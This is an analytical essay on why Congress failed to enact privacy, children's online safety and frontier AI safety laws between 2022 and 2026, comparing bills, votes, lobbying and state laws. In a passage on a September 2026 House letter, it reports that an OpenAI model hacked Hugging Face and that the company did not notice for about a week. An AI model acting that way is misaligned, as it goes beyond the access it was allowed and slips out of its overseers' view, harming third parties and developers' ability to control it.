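By 2024 McMorris Rodgers chaired the House committee, and she and Cantwell tried to settle their differences in the American Privacy Rights Act. Their April draft included a stronger right to sue and again overrode most state laws. A House subcommittee advanced it in May. A new draft in June dropped the civil rights protections and the rules on algorithms, apparently to win Republican votes, and civil rights groups withdrew their support. House Republican leaders, including Steve Scalise, still objected, above all to the right to sue. McMorris Rodgers canceled the full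 committee's markup on 27 June, minutes before it was due to start.

For a few weeks, the chairs of both commerce committees supported a binding federal duty to assess some AI systems for harms such as discrimination, though not for catastrophes.

Members of both parties wrote each privacy bill, so partisan conflict alone doesn't explain why the bills failed. House leaders objected to different parts of the same compromise. Pelosi objected to the 2022 bill's effect on California's law, and Republican leaders in 2024 objected to the lawsuits that year's bill would have allowed.

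Congress enacted one narrow privacy law in 2024. McMorris Rodgers and Pallone wrote the bill to stop data brokers (companies that trade in personal information) from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. The House passed it 414 to 0, and it became law in the same April package as the TikTok measure.

### The Republican privacy bill of 2026

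Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee then started again without Democrats. They convened a working group in February 2025, according to *US Republicans introduce latest comprehensive privacy legislation*, by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The group's leader, John Joyce of Pennsylvania, introduced its bill, the SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413), on 22 April 2026. Republicans on the Financial Services Committee introduced a separate bill for financial data at the same time, according to the Energy and Commerce Committee's announcement, *Committees on Energy and Commerce and Financial Services Introduce Pair of Privacy*. The two committees could therefore divide the subject without fighting over it.

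The SECURE Data Act would let people delete or correct their data, stop companies from selling it, and opt out of targeted advertising. They could also refuse automated profiling for decisions with legal effects. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce the bill, but individuals could not sue under it, and it would override every state law related to its provisions. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that members of both parties considered the bill friendly to business but disagreed about whether that was good.

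Democrats criticized the SECURE Data Act at its first hearing, on 3 June. Pallone said the bill would invalidate state laws on subjects including wiretapping, robocalls and children's online safety. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center called it "weaker than the weakest state law," LaCasse reports in *US SECURE Data Act faces criticism during first hearing in Congress*. California's privacy agency and a coalition of 18 state attorneys general also opposed it. Even two Republicans had doubts about how consent would work, and one of them, Kat Cammack of Florida, wanted companies to ask people's permission before sharing their data.

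Preemption had become harder to negotiate since 2022, as the number of states with comprehensive privacy laws grew from five to 22 by June 2026. Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance told the hearing that having fewer state laws might have made earlier attempts easier. She added that 21 of the 22 laws share the same core structure, though legislators keep amending them. A federal law based on that structure would be relatively simple for companies to follow, but people in states with stricter rules would lose the most protection.

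Companies had influenced that structure from the start. Reuters reported in 2021 that an Amazon lobbyist had given a Virginia senator a draft of what became the state's privacy law. Kentucky later enacted a similar law, and LaCasse reports that the SECURE Data Act is largely based on Kentucky's. Pallone therefore had some grounds for saying that Republicans had assembled the bill from "industry-friendly state privacy laws." But state legislators still chose to pass those laws, and Joyce's group could have preferred the model simply because so many states already used it.

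The argument about competition with China came up only briefly at the hearing, where most of the debate was about state laws, consent and enforcement. IANS's *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026) quotes Brett Guthrie, the committee's chairman, as saying the United States was competing with China "to innovate." Roll Call has "to regulate," which makes less sense because he was contrasting his bill with European regulation.

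The SECURE Data Act does not appear to have received a markup by early December 2026, and it had no Senate companion when the House held its hearing. Senators made more progress with a narrower bill. On 30 July the Senate's health committee voted 22 to 0 for the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, which would protect health app and wearable device data that existing medical privacy law does not cover, according to Mondaq's *HIPRA Advances Out Of Senate HELP Committee*.

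### The Kids Online Safety Act in 2024

Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act, or KOSA, in February 2022, a few months after former Facebook employee Frances Haugen disclosed the company's research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. The bill's central provision, a duty of care, would require platforms to take reasonable care, when designing features, to prevent and reduce certain harms to minors, including eating disorders, compulsive use and sexual exploitation. If a platform recommended extreme dieting videos to a 13-year-old, for example, the FTC could argue that it had not taken reasonable care in designing its recommendations.

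The Senate combined KOSA with a children's privacy bill called COPPA 2.0. The original Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13. COPPA 2.0 would extend privacy protections to teenagers up to 16 and ban targeted advertising to minors. The Senate passed the combined bill 91 to 3 on 30 July 2024. Democrat Ron Wyden of Oregon and Republicans Rand Paul of Kentucky and Mike Lee of Utah voted against it. President Biden urged the House to pass it.

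Opponents on the left and right each feared that the other side would use the law to restrict speech, so changing who enforced it could reassure one side while alarming the other. The American Civil Liberties Union and others feared that officials in conservative states would use the duty of care against material about gender identity, sexuality or abortion. In early 2024 the sponsors took enforcement of the duty away from state attorneys general and left it to the FTC. Several LGBTQ groups then dropped their opposition, but some conservatives feared that a Democratic FTC would treat religious or anti-abortion messages as harmful to children.

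The sponsors replied that the duty applied to a platform's design, not its users' speech. But a feature like an automatic feed usually harms someone through the material it shows them, so a cautious company might remove lawful posts about eating disorders, including helpful ones. Courts took such objections seriously. In August 2024 a federal appeals court kept part of a California children's law on hold because requiring companies to assess and reduce children's exposure to harmful content probably violated the First Amendment.

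Meta and Google led the industry's opposition to KOSA, while Microsoft, Snap and X supported the bill. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Meta, Google and their allies emphasized the danger to anti-abortion speech when talking to conservatives and the danger to LGBTQ speech when talking to liberals. Either fear was a reason to delay the bill, so the opponents didn't need to agree on which speech was at risk.

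The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a version of KOSA with a weaker duty of care in September 2024. Speaker Mike Johnson said he supported the aim of protecting children but worried about censorship, and he never brought the bill to the floor. In December the Senate sponsors worked with X on a version they hoped would answer the free-speech objections. Elon Musk, who had just helped Donald Trump win the presidency, endorsed it. Leaders still left KOSA out of the year-end legislation, and it expired when that Congress ended.

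Supporters of the bill noted that in the same month, Meta had announced a $10 billion data center in Louisiana, Johnson and Scalise's home state. The project gave the two leaders a reason to stay on good terms with the company, but nobody has shown that it affected their decision. Johnson's free-speech objection could have been sincere, and companies could also have encouraged it because it was useful to them.

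### A House bill and a Senate bill

The House returned to the subject with its own package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act. Its privacy provisions were initially divisive. Congress Docket's *Full Committee Markup of Nine Bills* lists a House version of COPPA 2.0 that passed subcommittee by only 14 to 10. In March 2026 the full committee narrowly approved the KIDS Act, which would have displaced many state laws.

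Guthrie and Pallone then negotiated a new text. *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* (Bernard, 2026) compares it with the March text. The new text displaces only weaker state laws and adds a version of COPPA 2.0. Several of its measures also protect users whom a platform should have known were minors. The March text generally required the platform to know that users were minors or to have deliberately ignored the signs.

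Like the March text, the new text left out the Senate's duty of care. It would instead require platforms to have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" for a shorter list of harms, which omits eating disorders, depression and anxiety. A company could probably comply by writing a sensible policy and following it, even if one of its features was still bad for children. The Senate version would let the FTC challenge the feature itself.

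On 29 June 2026 the House passed the KIDS Act 267 to 117 under suspension of the rules, where it needed 256 votes. It was the first version of KOSA to pass the House, according to SAN's *Parents get tools, critics see risks in House online safety bill*. *US House passes bipartisan online child safety bill* (Turan, 2026) notes that the package would also require AI companies to have their chatbots disclose that they aren't human. This suggests that House leaders were willing to schedule mandatory AI rules as part of a popular bill about children, though the requirement wouldn't make the package a frontier AI safety law.

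Senate supporters of KOSA had tried to stop the vote. Cantwell and Blumenthal asked the House to wait, and Blackburn called the duty of care a red line, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). NetChoice, an industry group whose members include Meta and Google, opposed both bills on free-speech grounds but considered the House version better than the Senate's "disastrous censorship regime."

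Cantwell's objection helps explain why someone who wants strict rules might reject weak ones. Social media companies had recently lost cases in New Mexico and California, and she said the House bill would let companies get such cases dismissed. If she was right, the bill could leave children with less protection than they already had. Many Democrats objected to weak federal AI rules on similar grounds.

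The Senate Commerce Committee, now chaired by Ted Cruz, approved its own version of KOSA on 5 August. *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) describes the vote as unanimous. On 30 September Blumenthal asked the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but Paul objected, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*.

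The bill probably had enough votes to pass the Senate. It had 76 cosponsors, more than the 60 votes needed to end debate, and 91 senators had voted for an earlier version. Majority Leader John Thune could have overcome Paul's objection if he had been willing to use the floor time. He might have been waiting for an agreement with the House, since a Senate vote alone wouldn't have made the bill law.

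The White House was also working with Blackburn on a package that would combine KOSA, app-store age checks and deepfake protections with limits on state AI laws. Biometric Update's *US child safety bill advances as lawmakers debate age assurance, AI rules* describes this as a trade, because limiting state AI regulation was one of the industry's top federal priorities. Supporters of these limits had a reason to save KOSA for such a deal rather than pass it alone, but there is no direct evidence that this delayed the bill.

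Other children's bills were also unfinished. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves, but the House hadn't taken it up by mid-November. On 1 September a House subcommittee set aside a proposed ban on social media for children and instead advanced a bill on consent to data collection (Roll Call, *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate*, 2026). The bill most likely to pass by the end of the year came from Josh Hawley and Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. It would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly helped it happen. Senators had put it in a package of amendments to the annual defense bill (Mollenkamp, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, 2026).

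Connecticut Public's *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress* (2026) reported at the end of November that the Senate had not yet held a floor vote on KOSA in this Congress. Congress had enacted some narrower laws, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act and a 2024 law that makes platforms report more kinds of child exploitation, but not KOSA, COPPA 2.0 or a comprehensive privacy law. Both chambers had passed versions of COPPA 2.0 in 2026, and the Senate had passed a version of KOSA in 2024 and the House in 2026, but they had never agreed on the same text of either bill.

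### Comparing the three subjects

The table compares the main bills on each subject since 2022. The entries on public attention are rough judgments because few pollsters asked voters to rank privacy or children's online safety against other issues.

| | Comprehensive privacy | Children's online safety | Frontier AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public salience | Broad support but little sign that it decided votes | High visibility; bereaved parents campaigned for years | Low at first; 44% of voters called AI very important in October 2026 |
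| Industry position | Wanted one national law; opposed private lawsuits | Divided; Meta and Google opposed KOSA, while Microsoft, Snap and X backed it | Divided over binding duties; much of it wanted preemption |
| Preemption dispute | Central from the start | Less important in 2024; the House adopted a floor in 2026 | Absent from the mild House bills of 2024; central by 2026 |
| Committee conflict | The House committee and the Senate chair disagreed in 2022 | The two chambers' commerce committees backed different texts | Several committees had claims; the June 2026 draft faced up to eight |
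| Presidential stance | Biden wanted a law; Trump's position was less clear | Biden backed KOSA; Trump's White House tried to combine it with AI preemption | Biden favored some duties; Trump mostly opposed them |
| Furthest stage | Approved 53 to 2 by a House committee in 2022 | Passed each chamber, in different versions and different years | Bills with clear frontier duties introduced, with no known markup |

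KOSA is the best evidence that public concern isn't enough to pass a technology law. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, Mark Zuckerberg apologized to parents in the audience whose children had died. Six months later almost every senator voted for the bill, but the House never passed it. Even if voters had cared as much about frontier models as about children's safety online, a frontier AI safety law could have failed in the same way.

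Public concern may still have had some effect, since the children's bills got much further than the AI bills and House leaders eventually scheduled one. But the evidence that children's safety mattered to voters comes mostly from activism and news coverage. Pew Research Center found in 2023 that 81 percent of adults wanted social media companies to require parental consent for minors' accounts, but that measures support for the requirement rather than how much the issue mattered to them.

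The privacy bills show that a technology bill can stall without lawmakers worrying much about China. Republican leaders canceled the 2024 markup mainly over lawsuits, and Pelosi held back the 2022 bill over California's law. The China argument may still have contributed to the AI bills' failure, because different bills can fail for different reasons. The narrow law on data brokers suggests that rivalry with China can even help pass a privacy measure that restricts foreign adversaries.

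Guthrie and Pallone also changed the preemption terms of the children's package, replacing a ceiling on state laws with a floor that states could exceed. The package had barely got through committee, but it then won two-thirds of the House. Guthrie chairs one of the two committees considering the FRONTIER Act, so he has already accepted a floor like the one in Lori Trahan's revision. But the House and Senate still disagreed about the duty of care in the children's bills. Negotiators on a frontier bill could likewise agree on state laws and still disagree just as much about how strict the federal duties should be.

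These three failures are not independent. Johnson controlled the House floor when KOSA stalled in 2024 and when the AI bills stalled in 2026. Cruz, Cantwell, Guthrie and Pallone played important roles in more than one of these subjects. A leader's general dislike of technology regulation or a shortage of floor time could explain several of the failures.

### How frontier AI differs

Frontier AI is a newer subject. Mitt Romney and his colleagues introduced the first Senate bill with clear frontier duties in December 2024, and the FRONTIER Act dates only from July 2026. KOSA took more than two years from introduction to reach a Senate vote, so it is unremarkable that the FRONTIER Act did not get a floor vote within a few months. The subject's newness is a weaker explanation for why the Senate Commerce Committee left S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, without a markup for 14 months.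 The same committee unanimously approved KOSA about five months after its introduction in 2022.

The frontier bills would also regulate far fewer companies than a comprehensive privacy law, which affects retailers, banks, airlines and many small firms. The head of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce told the June hearing that her mostly small-business members needed a single set of rules. The frontier bills would give most businesses no direct compliance costs to object to.

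Regulating only a few firms doesn't necessarily make a law easier to pass. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. A few AI companies can coordinate their lobbying, while a safety law's benefits are spread across the public. But the companies would have to agree with one another, and some wanted federal duties. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, told the conference that Saxena covered that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. KOSA's sponsors never had comparable agreement with Meta and Google on the duty of care.

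Free speech is probably a smaller obstacle for frontier AI bills than for KOSA, whose critics could describe lawful posts that a cautious platform might delete. A duty to protect model weights from theft, or to report that a model has escaped its developer's control, raises few such problems. Developers could still argue that mandatory safety reports are compelled speech, and courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's output.

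The biggest difference may be in the harms. Lawmakers who supported KOSA could point to particular children, and to internal company documents about them. State attorneys general could sue over harm that had already happened. In August 2026 they announced a settlement in which Meta would pay up to about $17 billion, subject to court approval. On 3 November, 45 state and territorial attorneys general cited the settlement in asking Congress to pass the Senate version of KOSA, arguing that a settlement with one company couldn't protect children across the whole industry.

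The catastrophes that the frontier bills are meant to prevent have not happened, so no comparable victims can testify or sue. The Hugging Face breach was real, but it killed no one, and Trump could still dismiss the larger danger as a hoax.

Researchers dispute the harms of social media too. In a 2019 analysis of three large surveys, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in teenagers' well-being. Such an average can hide severe harm to a small number of children, and it doesn't show the effect of any one feature. Almost every senator voted for KOSA despite this dispute. Scientific disagreement about AI risk therefore needn't prevent Congress from legislating, although members can ignore such disagreement more easily when they have met the victims' parents.

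## What separates the explanations

All seven explanations predict that Congress would pass no frontier AI safety law, so the lack of a law doesn't help us choose between them. Their predictions about other cases differ. If Congress was too divided to regulate AI at all, no AI rule should have become law. If industry opposition was enough to stop a safety law, state legislatures should have failed too. If party leaders were the obstacle, a bill should have passed once it got a vote. If preemption or the president was the obstacle, bills without that obstacle should have done better.

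### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress did pass one AI rule quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that the law makes it a federal crime, in certain circumstances, to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, of people without their consent. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of receiving notice, and the FTC enforces this requirement. Offenders can go to prison for up to two years, or three if the victim is a minor, according to Legisletter's *S. 146*.

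Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who later negotiated over the Senate safety bill, first introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent that December, and leaders put it in the first version of the year-end spending bill. Republicans dropped that version after Donald Trump and Elon Musk attacked it, so the act died at the same time as the committee-approved AI bills. Cruz reintroduced it on 16 January 2025. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February, the House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and Trump signed it on 19 May.

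The Take It Down Act had unusually broad support. Melania Trump campaigned for it at the Capitol, and President Trump told Congress he looked forward to signing it. Meta, Google, Microsoft and Snap backed it. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes the law but acknowledges the tech industry's "overwhelming" support. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that platforms would delete lawful images to meet the law's removal deadline, but they persuaded almost nobody in Congress.

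| Condition | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Frontier safety bills of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Teenage victims described what had happened to them | The worst harms had not happened |
| Industry | Large platforms supported it | Companies disagreed |
| White House | The first lady campaigned for it | Trump called the danger a hoax |
| Committee | Cruz, the lead sponsor, chaired Senate Commerce | No introduced bill had the committee chair as its lead sponsor |
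| State laws | Every state had a law on intimate images, though many did not cover AI | A few states had laws, and members disagreed about displacing them |
| Enforcement | Prosecutors and the FTC | New testing programs, auditors or emergency powers |

The entry on state intimate-image laws comes from NAAG's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*. Congress was mostly filling a gap in those laws, so members didn't have to resolve a dispute over preemption first.

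The TAKE IT DOWN Act shows that Congress could pass an AI rule in these years. But the Act had every advantage listed in the table, so we can't tell from this case alone which of them the frontier bills most needed.

Other cases narrow down the explanations a little. The Kids Online Safety Act had sympathetic victims and passed each chamber in some version, but it never became law, so visible harm isn't enough to get a bill enacted. Congress passed the TikTok law despite opposition from the app's owner, so it doesn't always need a company's consent. Company support isn't enough either, since Congress didn't authorize the AI Safety Institute when OpenAI and Anthropic asked it to.

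The energy permitting law of December 2026 put a new electricity duty on data centers, but the tech industry welcomed it and Trump praised its Democratic sponsors by name, according to Neenan (2026), in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*. A vote on the pending chip export measures would be a harder test, because it would show whether Congress can pass an AI-related rule that a leading company has fought. Even then, passage would show only that Congress can overcome a company's resistance when members see the rule as a way to restrain China, and frontier safety advocates need evidence that it can do so more broadly.

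### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois enacted frontier safety laws while Congress did not.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed it.

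New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. It requires AI developers to have safety plans and to report incidents within 72 hours. Leading the Future argued that laws like it would help China win the AI race.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Saxena reported that the June House draft would have federalized this frontier safety law, among others.

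These laws show that industry opposition and the China argument are not always enough to stop a safety law. The same opposition may still have been enough in Congress, which differs from these states in several ways. None of the three legislatures needs a 60 percent vote to end debate on an ordinary bill. Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship in all three states. A state legislature also doesn't have to decide whether to override the laws of 50 states, and the president can't veto its bills.

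Opponents did weaken the laws. SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and SB 53 left that requirement out. Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum fines. The enacted laws mostly require companies to disclose information, which several developers said they already did.

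Bills in other states had mixed results. In Utah, where Republicans hold both chambers and the governorship, Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection. He withdrew it in 2026, Keith reported, after the White House called it "unfixable." Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed a weaker replacement for the state's 2024 AI law. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law after the trade association CCIA asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast.

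Party control therefore explains part of the difference between states, but Colorado shows that Democratic control doesn't guarantee a strict law. A frontier safety law in a Republican state would be more useful evidence than a fourth in a Democratic state, because it would show that supporters can win without Democratic control. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill next session.

To show that lobbying stopped a federal bill, we would need evidence of what companies asked committee chairs and leaders to do, and of how those chairs and leaders responded. A memo from a chair's staff recommending against a markup because of a company's objections would be strong evidence. Historians may have to wait for it, because House committee records generally stay closed for 30 years and Senate ones for 20. A leak or a staff member's account could come sooner.

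### Votes that never took place

Party whips count votes privately, and no whip count on a frontier safety bill appears to have become public. That leaves cosponsors, letters and members' statements as evidence of how many votes a bill would have received.

The number of cosponsors can be a poor guide to whether a bill will get a vote or pass. The TAKE IT DOWN Act had 21 cosponsors in the Senate and passed there without objection, while the Kids Online Safety Act had 76 and didn't get a floor vote in 2026. The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors in the 435-member House by mid-November 2026, which may only mean that its sponsors hadn't recruited many colleagues.

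On 15 September 2026, ten House members asked Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries to "immediately take up legislation" on AI oversight, security and transparency, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Three of the ten were Republicans: Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania. The group complained that OpenAI had been unaware for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face. But they pointed to dozens of bipartisan bills without choosing one, so even these members might have disagreed over a specific bill.

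We can infer even less about the likely vote from John Kennedy's attempt to pass his kill-switch bill by unanimous consent. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it by objecting on 16 September, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He suggested a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Two weeks later, Paul also blocked the Kids Online Safety Act, which probably had more than enough votes to pass.

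The best guide may be the data center bill that failed in the Senate that month, because members had to vote on it. It had passed the House almost unanimously, so House Democrats' votes were a very poor predictor of the Senate result. Four Democrats, including Klobuchar, voted to advance it, CBS News reported. A mild safety bill backed by every Republican and the same four Democrats would still have been three votes short. Klobuchar's agreement with John Thune and Cruz might therefore not have won her party's support, although a bill that imposed real duties could have attracted Democrats who considered the data center bill a fraud.

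We don't know whether a safety bill would have passed. A recorded vote would settle the question only if members thought the bill might become law, since they can vote for a bill they expect to fail with few consequences. The most informative result would be a House vote on the FRONTIER Act followed by a Senate vote to end debate on the same text.

### A bill without preemption, or a different president

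Some bills that failed had no preemption clause, and some failed under a president who favored AI safeguards. These cases are a rough test of whether dropping preemption or having a supportive president would have been enough to pass a law.

| | President favored some duties | President mostly opposed them |
|---|---|---|
| No preemption | The mild House bills of 2024 failed | S. 2938, the Energy Department testing bill, stalled |
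| Preemption | No frontier bill tested this combination | The FRONTIER Act as introduced stalled |

The 2024 bills had both advantages and still failed. But they reached the end of the session with an outgoing president and Republicans about to take control, so they were hardly tested under good conditions. They also relied on voluntary testing, and a bill with stronger requirements might have faced different opponents.

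No frontier AI bill tested the combination of preemption and a president who wanted a law. The 2024 privacy bill included preemption, and President Biden wanted a privacy law, but House Republican leaders stopped it. If Kamala Harris had won the 2024 election and Republicans had still won both chambers, she would have faced the same problem, because Speaker Johnson would have decided which AI bills got a House vote.

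Drafts from the talks between Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz could show how much preemption mattered, because negotiators often bracket text they haven't agreed on. If only the clause preempting state laws was still in brackets when the talks stalled, dropping it might have produced a bill. If the duty of care and the power to block releases were also in brackets, dropping preemption would have left most of the disagreement in place. The clearest evidence of the president's role would be his decision on a bill that had passed both chambers, followed by a formal White House statement on a bill about to reach the floor.

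### Four moments

The grid compares the seven explanations with four events. In December 2024 the mild AI bills lapsed. In July 2025 the Senate struck the moratorium on state AI laws. In December 2025 Congress left preemption out of the defense bill. In autumn 2026 the Senate talks stalled and the House went home early. "Fits" means that the explanation would have led an observer to expect the event, which is a weaker claim than that it caused the event.

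| Explanation | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry lobbying | Does not fit: leading developers wanted the institute authorized | Does not fit: much of the industry wanted preemption and lost | Cannot tell: industry lost on preemption, but Nvidia kept out chip limits | Cannot tell: companies disagreed, and their private requests are unknown |
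| Party division and floor control | Fits: no floor votes, and talks between the parties failed | Does not fit: both parties voted to strike it | Fits: negotiators needed Democrats, who opposed preemption | Fits: House leaders scheduled no vote, and senators agreed on no text |
| Committee rivalry | Does not fit: the bills had cleared committee | Does not fit: the commerce committees' leaders backed it | Cannot tell: leaders negotiated privately | Does not fit: the main Senate negotiators sat on one committee |
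| Dispute over state laws | Does not fit: the House bills overrode no state law | Fits: opponents refused to give up state laws | Fits: the same objection returned | Cannot tell: it was one of several unsettled terms |
| Presidents | Cannot tell: Biden was sympathetic, but Trump was about to take office | Does not fit: Trump's administration wanted the moratorium | Cannot tell: Trump lost on preemption, but the White House helped stop chip limits | Fits: Trump dismissed the danger and the need for new laws |
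| Competition with China | Does not fit: voluntary testing would have delayed nobody | Does not fit: the argument for preemption failed | Does not fit: it failed again, despite Trump's support | Cannot tell: Johnson used it, but he had other objections |
| Weak voter interest | Fits: members faced little pressure to act | Cannot tell: officials and advocacy groups led the opposition | Cannot tell: few voters were following the talks | Cannot tell: alarm rose, but data centers got more attention |

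Seven of the 28 entries fit, 11 do not and 10 are unclear. Adding up the marks is a poor way to choose an explanation. Two of the four events were attempts to override state laws without adding safety duties, so they show who could win a fight over AI policy but don't directly test why safety bills failed. The row on party division fits most often partly because it combines two claims, that the votes were missing and that leaders withheld a vote, which makes it easier to fit to events.

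An explanation that doesn't fit one moment can still fit another, so the grid most weakens the claim that one cause explains the whole period.

### When several obstacles are each enough

A common test of a cause is whether the result would have been different without it, but this test fails when several causes are each sufficient. In a standard legal example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Removing just one fire would not have saved the house, so the test wrongly implies that neither fire caused the damage.

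S. 2938 could be a similar case. Suppose that Cruz would never have scheduled a markup, Johnson would never have allowed a House vote, and Trump would have vetoed the bill with enough support to prevent an override. Replacing Cruz with a friendlier chairman would not have saved the bill, and neither would replacing only Johnson or only Trump. Someone who tested each of them this way could wrongly conclude that none of the three mattered, even though any one of them would have been enough to stop the bill.

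The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a better test in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). Under it, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. If two fires were each enough to cause the damage, both count as causes. Cruz's decision not to schedule a markup would also count, even if the bill would have died later anyway. A veto that Trump never had the chance to use is harder to count as a cause, unless members held the bill back because they expected it.

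A bill that dies in committee never reaches a whip count or a veto, so committee chairs may appear to have had more influence than they did, and the president less.

The result is similar when no obstacle is certain to stop a bill. Suppose a bill needs the support of a committee chair, the House leaders, 60 senators and the president, and has an independent 20 percent chance of getting it from each of these four. Its chance of becoming law is 0.16 percent. If one of them is certain to agree, the chance rises fivefold, but only to 0.8 percent. With two certain to agree it is 4 percent, and with three it is 20 percent. A reform that removes one obstacle can therefore greatly improve a bill's chances and still produce no visible result while the others remain.

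The obstacles are connected. If Trump had endorsed a safety bill, some Republican senators would probably have followed him, and Johnson would have had more reason to schedule it. A serious accident could change the views of voters, leaders and the president at once. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, for example, had support from the White House and the platforms, which gave members in both chambers little reason to resist it.

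The midterms removed one obstacle, Republican control of the floor. National Law Review lists the veto, the filibuster, disagreements among Democrats and the calendar as limits on what the new majority can pass. Keith reported on 1 December that neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center expected a comprehensive AI law within a year. If they are right, the lack of a law won't prove that Republican leaders were blameless in 2026, because the remaining obstacles could be enough to stop a bill on their own.
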